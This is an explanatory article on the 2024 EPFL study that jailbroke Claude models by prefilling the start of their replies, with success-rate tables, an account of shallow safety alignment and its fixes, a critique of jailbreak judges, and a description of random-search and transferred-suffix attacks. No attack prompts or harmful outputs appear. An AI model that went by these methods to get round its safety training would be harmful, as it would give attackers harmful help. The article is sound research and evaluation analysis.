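# The 2024 prefilling attack on Claude models by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion

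## The study and how prefilling works

In April 2024, three computer scientists at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, reported that they could get every Claude model they tested to answer harmful requests by writing the first words of its reply themselves. Claude is a family of large language models made by the American AI company Anthropic, which trains them to refuse requests for help with things like weapons or fraud. Researchers call an input that gets a model to answer such a request a jailbreak. Most jailbreaks change only the question, but the EPFL attack also used prefilling, a feature that let developers write the opening of Claude's reply and have the model continue from there. The feature was part of Anthropic's API, the interface through which developers' software exchanges text with Claude. In a prefilling attack, the opening implies that the model has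 already agreed to a harmful request.

In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) attacked models from several companies and adapted the method to each one, hence "adaptive" in the title. Many of the models provided logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of possible next words. For those models, they ran a random search for strings of text that made the model more likely to agree. Claude didn't provide logprobs but did accept prefills, so they used prefills, and separately tried a string that had worked on GPT-4.

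Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion posted the paper as a preprint on 2 April 2024 and kept adding models through the summer. They also presented it as a poster at an AI safety workshop at ICML 2024, a machine-learning conference. On 20 September 2024 they added code and logs for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on which the attack again succeeded for every request. The final version followed in April 2025 for ICLR, another major machine-learning conference. In the early abstract they reported "nearly" 100% success on models other than Claude, and in the final one they reported 100% on a longer list. They reported 100% on all Claude models in both versions, but the 2025 version covered more of them.

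### Writing a reply one token at a time

A language model writes its reply in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, the software draws one, and the drawn token joins the text on which the next computation depends. If x is the request and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the reply, the token at position t comes from the distribution

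P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Nothing in this formula depends on who wrote the earlier tokens. In ordinary use the model produced them. With prefilling the developer fixes the first k of them, and Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, write the result as a process that starts at position k + 1, with its first draw from

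P(yₖ₊₁ | x, y₁, …, yₖ).

Because the prefill supplies the first k tokens, the model never samples y₁. For a harmful request, sampling y₁ usually determines whether the reply opens with "I cannot" or with an answer, so the model cannot begin with a refusal. It can still refuse at position k + 1 or later, if its training covered that situation.

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide for developers with sample code for Claude 2.1, lists three benefits of prefilling: steering the reply, controlling its format and keeping Claude in character during role-play. In its main example, Claude is asked to extract the name, size, price and colour from a product description as JSON, a data format in which a record begins with an opening brace. A later edition of the guide shows the replies with and without a prefill. Without one, Claude introduces the data with a sentence and adds a commentary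 after it, which would cause an error in a program that expects pure JSON. If the developer supplies the opening "{", the reply continues with the first field and contains only data.

Another of Anthropic's examples, in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, is closer to the attack. The user asks for Claude's favourite colour. In the prefill, Claude first denies having one and then chooses green, and the text ends at "because", so the model only has to write the reason.

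Anthropic had already found how much such an opening can change. In a test from 2023, Claude 2.1 scored 27% when it had to answer from one sentence buried in a very long document, and 98% once its reply began with a line announcing the most relevant sentence, as the software developer Simon Willison (2023) noted at the time. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's long context prompt hack shows the weirdness of LLMs*, a press report, the model had been reluctant to answer from a lone sentence that looked out of place. The ability was there all along, in other words, and a harmless prefill was enough to get past the reluctance. (Anthropic has since withdrawn the feature from newer models.)

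Vega, Chaudhary and colleagues had already attacked models by supplying the opening of the reply before April 2024. Their 2023 paper, *Bypassing the Safety Training of Open-Source LLMs with Priming Attacks*, tested Llama-2 and Vicuna, open-weight models that anyone can download and run with any text in any position. The team compared a bare phrase of agreement with a longer opening that started on the requested content and stopped in mid-sentence, on the theory that a model is unlikely to switch to a refusal partway through a sentence. On the Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters, a human reader judged 0.4% of replies harmful without an attack, 35% with the bare phrase and 91% with the longer opening. On Vicuna, the bare phrase worked about 85% of the time, and the longer opening added almost nothing.

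Vega and colleagues also pointed out that this attack doesn't work through an API that prevents users from writing the start of the reply. They left OpenAI's models out of their study because those models probably had this protection. Anthropic's API let users write the start of the reply as a documented feature, and the EPFL study used that feature to extend the attack from downloadable models to a commercial one.

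### Why refusal training gives way

A model that has learned to refuse could, in principle, still refuse after a bad opening, but many do not. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) give the best-known explanation in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a study from Princeton and Google DeepMind that also appeared at ICLR 2025. They argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, and they call the result shallow safety alignment.

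The argument rests on a piece of arithmetic. Let h be a harmful reply and h₁ its first token. The probability of the whole reply is a product:

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁).

Training that pushes the first factor to 0 makes the product 0, even if the second factor stays at 1. Such a model never produces h in ordinary use, and it would pass a safety test that consists only of questions. A prefill that supplies h₁ removes the first factor and leaves only the second, which in this case is 1.

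Real models seem to come fairly close to this extreme. Qi and colleagues started the replies of base models, which have had no safety training, with a refusal and let the models continue. On HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions, the base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful replies 68.6% of the time, but only 2.1% when the reply began with "I apologize, but I cannot". For Gemma-7B, a Google model, the rate fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Models evidently learn how to continue a refusal from ordinary text, so safety training can reach a good score by teaching only the opening. The safety-trained versions of both models opened with one of a few stock phrases in over 96% of cases.

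They then compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, along harmful answers that a jailbroken GPT-3.5 had written to the same 330 instructions. At each position they computed the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σᵥ P_trained(v) · log [P_trained(v) / P_base(v)],

where v runs over the possible next tokens. D is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as they part. For both Llama and Gemma it was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. A few words into a harmful answer, the safety-trained model was predicting much the same continuation as a model with no safety training.

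Qi and colleagues trace this to how developers train models. In supervised fine-tuning, a model imitates replies that people wrote, and people do not naturally write a reply that begins to explain a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, the model receives rewards for its own replies. Once it opens nearly all of them with a refusal, it rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises it for continuing one.

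To fix this, they built 256 of the missing examples, each from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time an example was used in training, the model saw the request followed by the refusal, as usual. The other half of the time, the request was followed by 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer and then, abruptly, the refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on these examples, mixed with harmless instructions that the model was trained to keep answering as before. The share of harmful replies changed as follows:

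| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Adversarial suffix, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Altered sampling settings, HEx-PHI requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |

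An adversarial suffix is a string, often meaningless, that an attacker adds to the request. The repair helped less against suffixes than against prefills, as expected, since its training examples look like prefills. It reduced the model's general usefulness only slightly. On AlpacaEval, a test of ordinary instructions, the model's win rate against a reference model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. An attacker able to retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its refusals.

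All these measurements come from small open-weight models. Qi and colleagues say Claude's prefill interface is open to the same exploit, but outsiders can't repeat their divergence measurement on Claude because it requires full probabilities from both the model and its base version, and they have access to neither. The claim that Claude's refusals were shallow in 2024 is inferred from the attack's success.

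### What later work has added

Researchers now tend to assume that the effect of training is concentrated at the start of a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) makes this assumption and describes a model trained to assess a request before committing to an answer, which spreads the effect over the assessment. Researchers disagree more about why the effect is concentrated at the start, and whether extending it further into the reply is the right solution.

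*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes shallow alignment to incomplete learning at later positions. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem based on a similar idea in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*. Suppose a base model, once it has seen the first few tokens of a refusal, gives each following token a probability above 1 − ε. The sensitivity of a probability p to the model's raw score for that token is p(1 − p), which vanishes as p approaches 1. Lyu and colleagues show that the gradient at those later positions stays below C√(2ε), where C limits how strongly the raw scores respond to changes in the model's parameters. When ε is small, there is almost no gradient at those positions, so nearly all of the change from training occurs in the opening tokens.

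The premise holds only loosely. On Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off at an average of around one half, where p(1 − p) is largest. Unless many individual tokens were close to certain, the bound is too loose to explain much. Lyu and colleagues present the measurement as support for a softer version of the assumption.

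Their experiments cast more doubt on the repair. They cut a refusal at a random point, inserted a short harmful passage and let the model continue. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9B continued the harmful passage in more than 75% of cases, even though the reply had begun safely. A developer interface that accepts any opening also accepts a partial refusal followed by harmful text.

Lyu and colleagues then retrained Llama-2-7B-Chat using the method of Qi and colleagues and compared it with a copy trained on plain refusals. Prefills of 25 tokens succeeded 75.3% of the time on the copy and 3.8% on the model trained with Qi's method, so the method also worked when another group tested it. With 100-token prefills the rates were 84.3% and 20.9%, and with 100-token spliced passages they were 85.8% and 34.3%. Qi's method may have been weaker at 100 tokens partly because Lyu and colleagues trained only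 on openings of exactly 50 tokens. Their own method, which trains the model to recover from the most damaging of 32 splice points, cut the success rate of 100-token splices to 5.9% but did no better than Qi's against prefills.

Models whose safety training reaches deeper into a response seem to resist prefilling better. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged training schedule suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly at positions 20 to 100 as a standard method did, and the resulting models were also more resistant to prefilling. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a different method, which does not train on prefills, cut the average success rate of prefilling on five models from 49.6% to 21.7%, though some of those models may still need training aimed at prefills.

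"Shallow" may be too strong a word for what happens inside the model. For *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025), researchers inserted the marker that opens the assistant's turn partway through a reply and read the model's internal state at that point. The state separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation was cleaner in longer replies. A model can therefore have a clear internal signal that it is writing something harmful and still keep writing it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, adds that the evidence for shallow alignment covers selected models and settings, and does not show that safety training changes only style.

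Open-weight models remained vulnerable to prefilling in 2026. Struppek and colleagues tried 23 kinds of prefill, in five variants each, on 50 models from six developers. On most of the large recent models, at least one variant worked for nearly every request. On the most resistant, Qwen3-Next Thinking, at least one worked for 75% of requests. The test favours the attacker because it allows 115 tries per request, and DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful answers to 83% of requests after the same number of tries without a prefill. But other models that had mostly refused when requests were simply repeated complied when prefills were added. Larger models were generally no safer than smaller ones.

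### How the EPFL study counted a success

Andriushchenko and colleagues used 50 requests from AdvBench, a public collection that Vega and colleagues had also drawn from. The researchers wrote one prompt template for each model and inserted every request into it without changing the rest of the text, so a high score cannot come from wording tailored to individual requests. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they combined the template with the prefill, and their reported score of 100% is for the two together.

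GPT-4 served as the judge, the model or rule that decides whether a reply counts as a jailbreak. It scored each reply from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted. That threshold is strict, but GPT-4 could only read the replies, not test whether the instructions in them would work. Vega and colleagues had noticed that replies to their own successful attacks were sometimes vague or wrong. GPT-4 also makes errors, and the choice of judge can change the results considerably. On the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, the longer opening used by Vega and colleagues had a 66% success rate according to Llama Guard, an automatic classifier, and 91% according to the human reader.

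The attack success rate is the share of the 50 requests for which at least one attempt got a 10, so each request counts for two percentage points. The paper calls attempts restarts, and "10 restarts" means up to ten attempts at the same request. Because the software draws tokens at random, a second attempt can succeed where the first failed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For example, a 30% chance of success per attempt becomes about 97% over ten attempts.

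## Prefilling results on each Claude model

The attack that reached 100% combined the prefill with Andriushchenko and colleagues' template, which dictates the form of the answer and discourages refusals. On most models, they needed more than one attempt. They also ran the attack without some of its parts, which shows roughly how much each part mattered. The table gives the share of the 50 requests on which GPT-4 gave a score of 10. Haiku, Sonnet and Opus are the small, medium and large versions of Claude 3, which Anthropic released in March 2024. Claude Instant was a cheaper model from the previous generation.

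| Model | Template only, 1 attempt | Prefill only, 1 attempt | Both, 1 attempt | Both, up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 72% | 82% | 100% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 30% | 92% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 16% | 14% | 64% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 64% | 96% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 34% | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 64% | 76% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 36% | 100% | 100% |

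Claude 2.1 reached 100% only when the researchers allowed up to 100 attempts per request.

### What the template and the prefill each did

On the Claude 3 models, most of the attack's success came from the prefill. With the template alone, a single attempt worked on one of the 50 requests for Sonnet and on none for Haiku or Opus. When the attacker also wrote the first words of the model's reply, a single attempt worked on 49 requests for Sonnet, 48 for Haiku and 38 for Opus. These results fit the idea that the models' refusals were shallow, meaning that they depended largely on how the reply began.

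On Claude 2.0, a single attempt succeeded on 92% of requests with or without the prefill. The rate depended instead on the template's position. It was 6% with the whole template in the user's message, and rose to 92% when the researchers moved the template's rules into the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions for the model. The same move did not raise the rate on Claude 2.1 or the Claude 3 models.

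On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the template alone worked on 48% of requests and the prefill alone on 36%, but together they worked on all 50 in one attempt. Even if the two had succeeded on entirely different requests, they would have covered only 84% separately. The effect was larger on Claude 3 Sonnet, where the template alone worked on 2%, the prefill alone on 34%, and the two together on 98%. One plausible reason is that the prefill sets how the reply begins and the template then gives the model a structure to follow.

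Some of the smaller gaps in the table are probably due to chance. Andriushchenko and colleagues report 96% in one table and 100% in another for the same test on Claude 3 Haiku (template, prefill, one attempt). The difference between 14% and 16% on Claude 2.1 is a single request. On Opus, the rate was 64% without the template and 76% with it, a difference of six requests, which is weak evidence that the template helped.

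In the June 2024 version of the paper, the researchers also offered a reason why Claude 3 was easier to jailbreak than Claude 2.1. Anthropic had said that the new models refused less often, and the researchers wrote that this correlated with vulnerability to jailbreaking in their findings. The remark no longer appears in the final version's section on Claude, and their figures supported it only weakly. Claude 3 was more vulnerable to prefilling than Claude 2.1 but about as resistant to the template alone, and the template worked without any prefill on Claude 2.0, the oldest of the full-sized models they tested.

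### What repeated attempts add

If all 50 requests are equally hard, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, should predict the success rate. For Opus, p is 0.76, and three attempts should already give 1 − 0.24³, or about 99%. Ten attempts were more than enough. For Claude 2.1, p is 0.14, and the formula predicts

1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 78%

after ten attempts. The observed rate was 64%.

We would expect a shortfall like this if some requests are harder than others. In the extreme case, a model that always answers 14% of the requests and never answers the rest would stay at 14% however often the attacker tried. Any variation in difficulty lowers the rate below what the formula predicts. But the Claude 2.1 figure is weak evidence of such variation because it rests on only seven successes. The true p could be anywhere from about 6% to 27%, which would put the formula's prediction anywhere from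 45% to 96%.

Claude 2.0 with the prefill alone is a clearer case. One attempt worked on 30% of requests, so the formula predicts 97% after ten, but the researchers got 68%. Even with p at 18%, the bottom of its 95% interval, the prediction would be 86%. So some requests were much harder than average for this model, and all ten attempts failed on 16 of the 50.

Over 100 attempts, the difficulty of a jailbreak has little effect on the measured success rate unless it is extreme. A request that works 3% of the time has a 95% chance of working at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Claude 2.1 could therefore refuse some requests 97 times out of 100 and still have a reported attack success rate of 100%. Whether that counts as a broken safeguard depends on the attacker. Somebody with a script can easily make 100 attempts, but they also have to find the one successful reply, which the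 researchers used GPT-4 to do. Somebody who tries only once or twice would find Claude 2.1 far harder to jailbreak than Claude 3 Sonnet.

Rates based on the best of many attempts are also hard to compare with other rates, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. They sent 160 supposedly harmful questions to the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes the model's choice of words very random. For 83% of the questions, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier evaluation had reported 88% for the EPFL team's template-and-suffix attack on the same model. The two evaluations did not use identical judges, and many of the questions were mild (some asked how adult websites make money), but the result shows that repetition alone can produce a high success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues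 want anyone who reports a best-of-many rate to show that the attack beats plain repetition.

Andriushchenko and colleagues tried the template on Claude without a prefill only once per request. They also tried it with a suffix borrowed from an attack on GPT-4, up to 100 times per request, and it never worked on Claude 2.1 or Claude 3 Opus. Repetition alone evidently does not explain the prefilling results on those two models.

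Andriushchenko and colleagues compare their 100% success rate on Claude 2.0 with a previous best of 61%, but another team measured that figure on different requests, so the comparison also needs care. The comparison with PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, is fairer because its 4% success rate comes from the same 50 requests.

Even with 50 successes out of 50, the true success rate could be somewhat below 100%. If the true rate were q, the chance of 50 successes would be q⁵⁰, which falls to 2.5% when q is about 0.93. The 95% interval runs from about 93% to 100%, and it applies only to similar requests, with the same number of attempts and the same judge. Chao et al., who created PAIR, chose the 50 requests from AdvBench to be distinct and varied, rather than drawing them at random from everything a malicious user might ask.

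### What GPT-4 accepted

Unusually, Claude 2.1 sometimes continued from the prefill by copying out the template's empty structure, with only the template's placeholder text under each step's heading. GPT-4 gave some of these replies a 10 even though they contained no information.

The researchers also used a rule-based judge, which searches a reply for stock refusal phrases and passes it if it finds none. This judge also accepted the empty replies. Such a test takes little computation and is easy to repeat, but Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, calls it a weak proxy because a reply that isn't a refusal can still be useless.

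Repeated attempts make such errors more serious, because one mistaken 10 is enough to credit a request. Suppose a model refuses every time, and the judge wrongly passes 2% of refusals, independently of one another. After ten attempts it would have credited 18% of the requests. After 100 attempts it would have credited

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%.

GPT-4 almost certainly misjudged fewer than 2% of ordinary refusals. The tests with the borrowed suffix used 50 requests with up to 100 attempts each, or up to 5,000 replies per model. If GPT-4 graded them all, a 2% error rate would have produced about 100 false successes each for Claude 2.1 and Opus, but there were none. The problem is with replies that open with agreement but then provide nothing useful, and a prefill makes every reply open with agreement.

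The two judges differed widely on Claude 2.1. With the template and prefill and one attempt per request, the rule-based judge counted 68% of attempts as successful, while GPT-4 counted only 14%. Presumably many replies contained neither a refusal nor an answer, and GPT-4 rejected most of them. With up to 100 attempts per request, however, GPT-4 had to wrongly accept only one reply for the request to count as a success. The success rate was then 100% according to GPT-4 and 86% according to the rule-based judge (80% in the paper's summary table).

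On Claude 3 Haiku, the judges disagreed in the opposite direction. With the prefill alone and up to ten attempts, the attack succeeded on 98% of requests according to GPT-4 and 32% according to the rule-based judge. Haiku may have answered the requests but added warnings containing the forbidden phrases, which would make GPT-4 right, or it may have followed the agreeable opening with a refusal or a harmless substitute, which would make the rule-based judge right. The rates alone don't show which happened. Adding the template raised the rule-based figure to 90%, but the template tells the model to avoid the kind of wording that the judge searches for, so the figure would probably have risen even if the answers had been no more useful.

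The two judges agreed more closely on the other Claude 3 models and Claude 2.0. With the template, a prefill and up to ten attempts, GPT-4 counted the attack as successful on 100% of requests for Opus, Sonnet and Claude 2.0, while the rule-based judge counted 86% for Opus and Sonnet and 92% for Claude 2.0. The rule-based judge's figures for Haiku and Sonnet were slightly lower after ten attempts than after one. That could not happen if it had searched all the attempts for a success, so it probably checked one reply per request, perhaps the one GPT-4 had chosen.

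Andriushchenko and colleagues read all the replies themselves and reported that false positives were common only on Claude 2.1. They marked that model's 100% success rate with a warning but did not lower it or say how many of the 50 successes were false positives. They also tried two other judges, Llama-3-70B and Llama Guard 2, but not on any Claude model. Llama-3-70B agreed with GPT-4 on every model compared, and Llama Guard 2 gave success rates between 86% and 98%. They acknowledged that even a reply with a perfect score does not always help an attacker, but added that the attacker could ask follow-up questions or request a longer answer.

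Uneven errors also affect how the models compare with one another. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate for single attempts as

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge accepts and FPR is the share of failures that it accepts. They give an example in which two models both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Because its errors fall differently, it measures 60% for one model and 46% for the other. They name Claude 2.1 as a real case of a judge behaving differently on one model. Here the correction would widen the gap in the table: Claude 2.1 was already the hardest model to jailbreak, and without the false positives it would look harder still.

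### Stricter scoring

In February 2024, before the EPFL paper appeared, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) complained in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* that papers often claimed success rates near 100% for jailbreaks that produced little of use. One published attack, which translated requests into Scots Gaelic, supposedly worked on GPT-4 43% of the time. When the Berkeley team repeated one of its showcase examples, GPT-4 appeared to comply, but its advice was too vague to act on.

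Their own evaluator, StrongREJECT, asks a language model whether the reply refuses and how specific and convincing it is. The score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2,

with the last two ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing reply with no content. The team compared several evaluators with human ratings of 1,361 replies. A search for refusal phrases overrated replies by 0.48 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The scoring prompt from the PAIR paper, which the EPFL team also gave to GPT-4, overrated them by 0.15, and StrongREJECT by 0.01. The 0.15 doesn't translate directly into an error in the Claude results, because it is an average over the whole scale and the EPFL team accepted only the top score.

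Souly and colleagues also criticized AdvBench and kept only 25 of its 520 requests for their own collection. Of the 520, 24 ask for bomb-making instructions, and others are vague or confused. The selection used on Claude avoids most of the repetition, but some of its requests may not have an answer that someone could check.

They found that the scores were inflated partly because jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. They applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests without a jailbreak, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also applied them to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks best at overcoming refusals tended to damage the answers most. API prefilling was not among the 37. There is less reason to expect this damage from a prefill, which leaves the request in plain language, than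 from a jailbreak that encodes the request. The template could do more damage, since it limits the model to a short answer in fixed steps.

The choice of opening also affects the answers. Many attacks, including the EPFL team's, aim for the same stock phrase of agreement followed by a restatement of the request. In *AdvPrefix*, Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2025) criticise this phrase because it often leads to incomplete or unrealistic answers. For each model, they choose openings that work well as prefills and that the model is fairly likely to produce by itself. When they used these openings as the target of an existing suffix search on Llama-3, the success rate under a stricter standard rose from 14% to 80%. If the same holds for Claude, better openings might have drawn more useful answers from it than the EPFL team got, even where GPT-4 rated the team's answers too generously.

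In *JADES*, Chu, Li and colleagues (2025) come closest to re-examining the EPFL results. Their method splits a harmful request into up to five weighted sub-questions, finds the sentences in the reply that address each one, and scores them separately. A numbered list of steps without any content gets no credit. They applied the method to the EPFL team's attack on four models, using 100 requests, and compared the results with those of JailbreakBench, a standard test whose judge gives one verdict on the whole reply.

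| Model | JailbreakBench judge | JADES, at least partial success | JADES, full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 90% | 49% | 6% |
| Vicuna-13B | 89% | 57% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 93% | 69% | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 72% | 10% |

The last column is probably too low. JADES gave the fully successful label to only 59% of the replies that people had labelled that way, and it labelled most of the rest partially successful. The evidence for the fall in the overall rate is stronger, and that fall was smallest for GPT-4, the most capable of the four models. Chu and colleagues did not test Claude or prefilling. The attack on Claude used the same kind of template, so a similar reduction in its success rate is plausible, but the size of that reduction is unknown.

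Mu has since compared JADES, StrongREJECT and four other evaluators on two sets of replies that people had labelled. JADES came first on both, agreeing with the human labels 92% and 95% of the time, and StrongREJECT came second. The JailbreakBench judge did worse. In the set without outright refusals, people rejected about 35% of the replies it passed. Mu ran it on a different language model from the one the EPFL team used, so the 35% is not an estimate of GPT-4's errors on Claude. But it comes from the kind of reply that caused trouble on Claude 2.1, which doesn't refuse but may not help either.

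Even these methods mostly judge whether an answer looks complete, so a recipe with the right headings and the wrong quantities can still pass. Chu and colleagues therefore built an optional fact-checking step, which raised accuracy by more than ten points, to 97%, on a small set of questions with known answers. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) describes a method that scores each reply against a reference answer, and *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2026) includes judges that can search the web before deciding. The EPFL team published its logs, so other researchers could apply the same checks to the Claude replies.

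## Comparison with random search and transferred suffixes

On models that provided logprobs, the EPFL team searched for a suffix that made the model likely to begin its reply with agreement, instead of writing the start of the reply themselves.

### How random search works

The attacker inserts the request into the template, adds a suffix, and reads the logprob of an agreeable first token, usually "Sure". A program then changes a few tokens of the suffix at random and queries the model again. If the logprob has risen, the program keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous suffix. It repeats this until the attack works or the budget runs out. If x is the request in its template and s is the suffix, the search tries to increase

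log P(y₁ = "Sure" | x, s).

A logprob of −7 means a probability of about 0.1%, and −0.7 means about 50%. Random search needs only logprobs from the model. GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), the best-known earlier suffix attack, also needs the model's weights, because it uses gradients to choose which tokens to change.

Random search makes an agreeable first token more likely, whereas prefilling supplies it. After that, both attacks depend on the model going on to comply. The search doesn't reward a useful continuation, so the template has to encourage one.

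On some models, random search often failed when it started from scratch. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore started the search for every other request from a suffix that had already worked on an easier one. They call this self-transfer and credit it with much of the attack's success and speed. It helps because a suffix can carry over between requests. According to *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, even a GCG suffix optimised for a single request on a single model can work on other requests and models.

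### Results on Llama, Gemma and GPT models

The success rates below use the same 50 requests and judge as the Claude results. A dash means the team reported no separate figure for that step.

| Model | Template only | With random search | With search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-13B | 0% | – | 100% |
| Llama-2-Chat-70B | 0% | – | 100% |
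| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o (custom template) | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2-7B | 8% | – | 12% |

The template alone never succeeded on the Llama-2 models, which the team tested with a system prompt telling them to avoid harmful content. On the smallest model, random search without self-transfer succeeded on half of the requests, and adding self-transfer raised that to 100%. The previous best success rate on that model was 92%, from an attack that rewrites requests using persuasion techniques. That attack needed ten attempts per request to reach 92%, and reached 46% with one.

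Some models needed no search. The template alone worked on every request for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and later for Nemotron-4-340B, a large model from Nvidia.

Random search was harder on GPT-4 Turbo than on the open-weight models because OpenAI's API gave logprobs only for the five most likely tokens, and those logprobs were noisy. The noise was the bigger problem, since Andriushchenko and colleagues could usually word the prompt so that "Sure" was among the five. When they sent the same query 1,000 times, with settings that should have made the output repeatable, the logprobs still varied. A higher logprob for "Sure" therefore didn't always mean that a suffix was better.

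R2D2 is the exception in the table. Its developers had trained it to withstand GCG suffixes, and even search with self-transfer had little effect on it. The team then switched to a template that shows the model an example of a harmful request being answered, and searched for a suffix that would make the reply start with "Step" instead of "Sure". The new template worked on 90% of requests without search and 100% with it. The same template alone scored 0% on Llama-2-Chat-7B.

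### What the attacks cost

A run of random search could take up to 10,000 steps, so one run for each of the 50 requests could take up to 500,000 queries. The team sometimes allowed several runs. Prefilling needed at most ten calls per request, or 500 for all 50 requests, on every Claude model except Claude 2.1.

The search usually stopped long before its limit. *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark paper that shares authors with the EPFL study, reports query counts for a different set of 100 requests. The search with self-transfer took an average of 2 queries per request on Vicuna, 3 on GPT-3.5, 25 on Llama-2 and about 1,000 on GPT-4. GCG used 256,000 queries per request on Llama-2 and succeeded on 3% of the requests. So prefilling did not need many fewer queries than a search that started from a good suffix on an easy model, but it needed far fewer than a search on a model like GPT-4.

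These counts exclude the work of writing the template and finding the first suffix. Prefilling on Claude also relied on a handwritten template, but less heavily. On Claude 3 Opus, prefilling without the template still worked on 96% of requests within ten attempts.

The number of queries is also an imperfect measure of how much computing an attack uses. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that two attacks can use the same number of replies but very different amounts of computing. A search step needs only the probabilities for the first token, while a prefilling call produces a whole reply. Even so, the search on GPT-4 used an average of 515,000 tokens per request, far more than ten replies would plausibly use.

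Prefilling also requires less skill than random search. The attacker fills in one more field of an ordinary API call, whereas random search requires code, a suitable target word and some patience with settings.

### Suffixes borrowed from GPT-4

Claude's API returned text without logprobs, so random search had no score to improve. Estimating the probability of "Sure" by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the replies that open with it would take many queries, because an opening with a probability of 0.1% appears about once in 1,000 replies and the search would need a fresh estimate at every step.

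The team instead used a transfer attack, adding one suffix that had worked on GPT-4 to the prompts for Claude. They made up to 100 attempts per request. The table compares the results with those for the template alone. In every test shown, the template's rules were in the system prompt and the rest was in the user's message.

| Model | Template only, 1 attempt | Template and suffix, 1 attempt | Template and suffix, up to 100 attempts |
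|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Instant 1.2 | 70% | 40% | 54% |
| Claude 2.0 | 92% | 90% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0% | 68% | 98% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2% | 70% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% | 96% | 96% |

The first two columns isolate the effect of the suffix only if the prompts in the first column had no suffix, which is almost certainly the case. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran the transfer and prefilling attacks from separate scripts, and they mention a suffix only for the transfer script. The scores also differ too much for the two sets of prompts to have been identical. With the whole template in the user's message, Claude 3 Sonnet answered 2% of requests in the template-only test and 86% in the transfer test.

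On that reading, the suffix accounts for nearly all of the success on Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet, and about half on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It had no measurable effect on Claude 2.0, where the template alone was enough. The 100% transfer result on that model is therefore not evidence that suffixes carry over from GPT-4 to Claude.

On Claude Instant, the suffix seems to have made the attack less effective. One attempt without it worked on 35 of the 50 requests, while up to 100 attempts with it worked on only 27. With one attempt each, the gap was 15 requests, which is too large to put down to chance. Unless the two scripts differed in some other way, a suffix tuned to one model can evidently weaken a prompt that works well on another.

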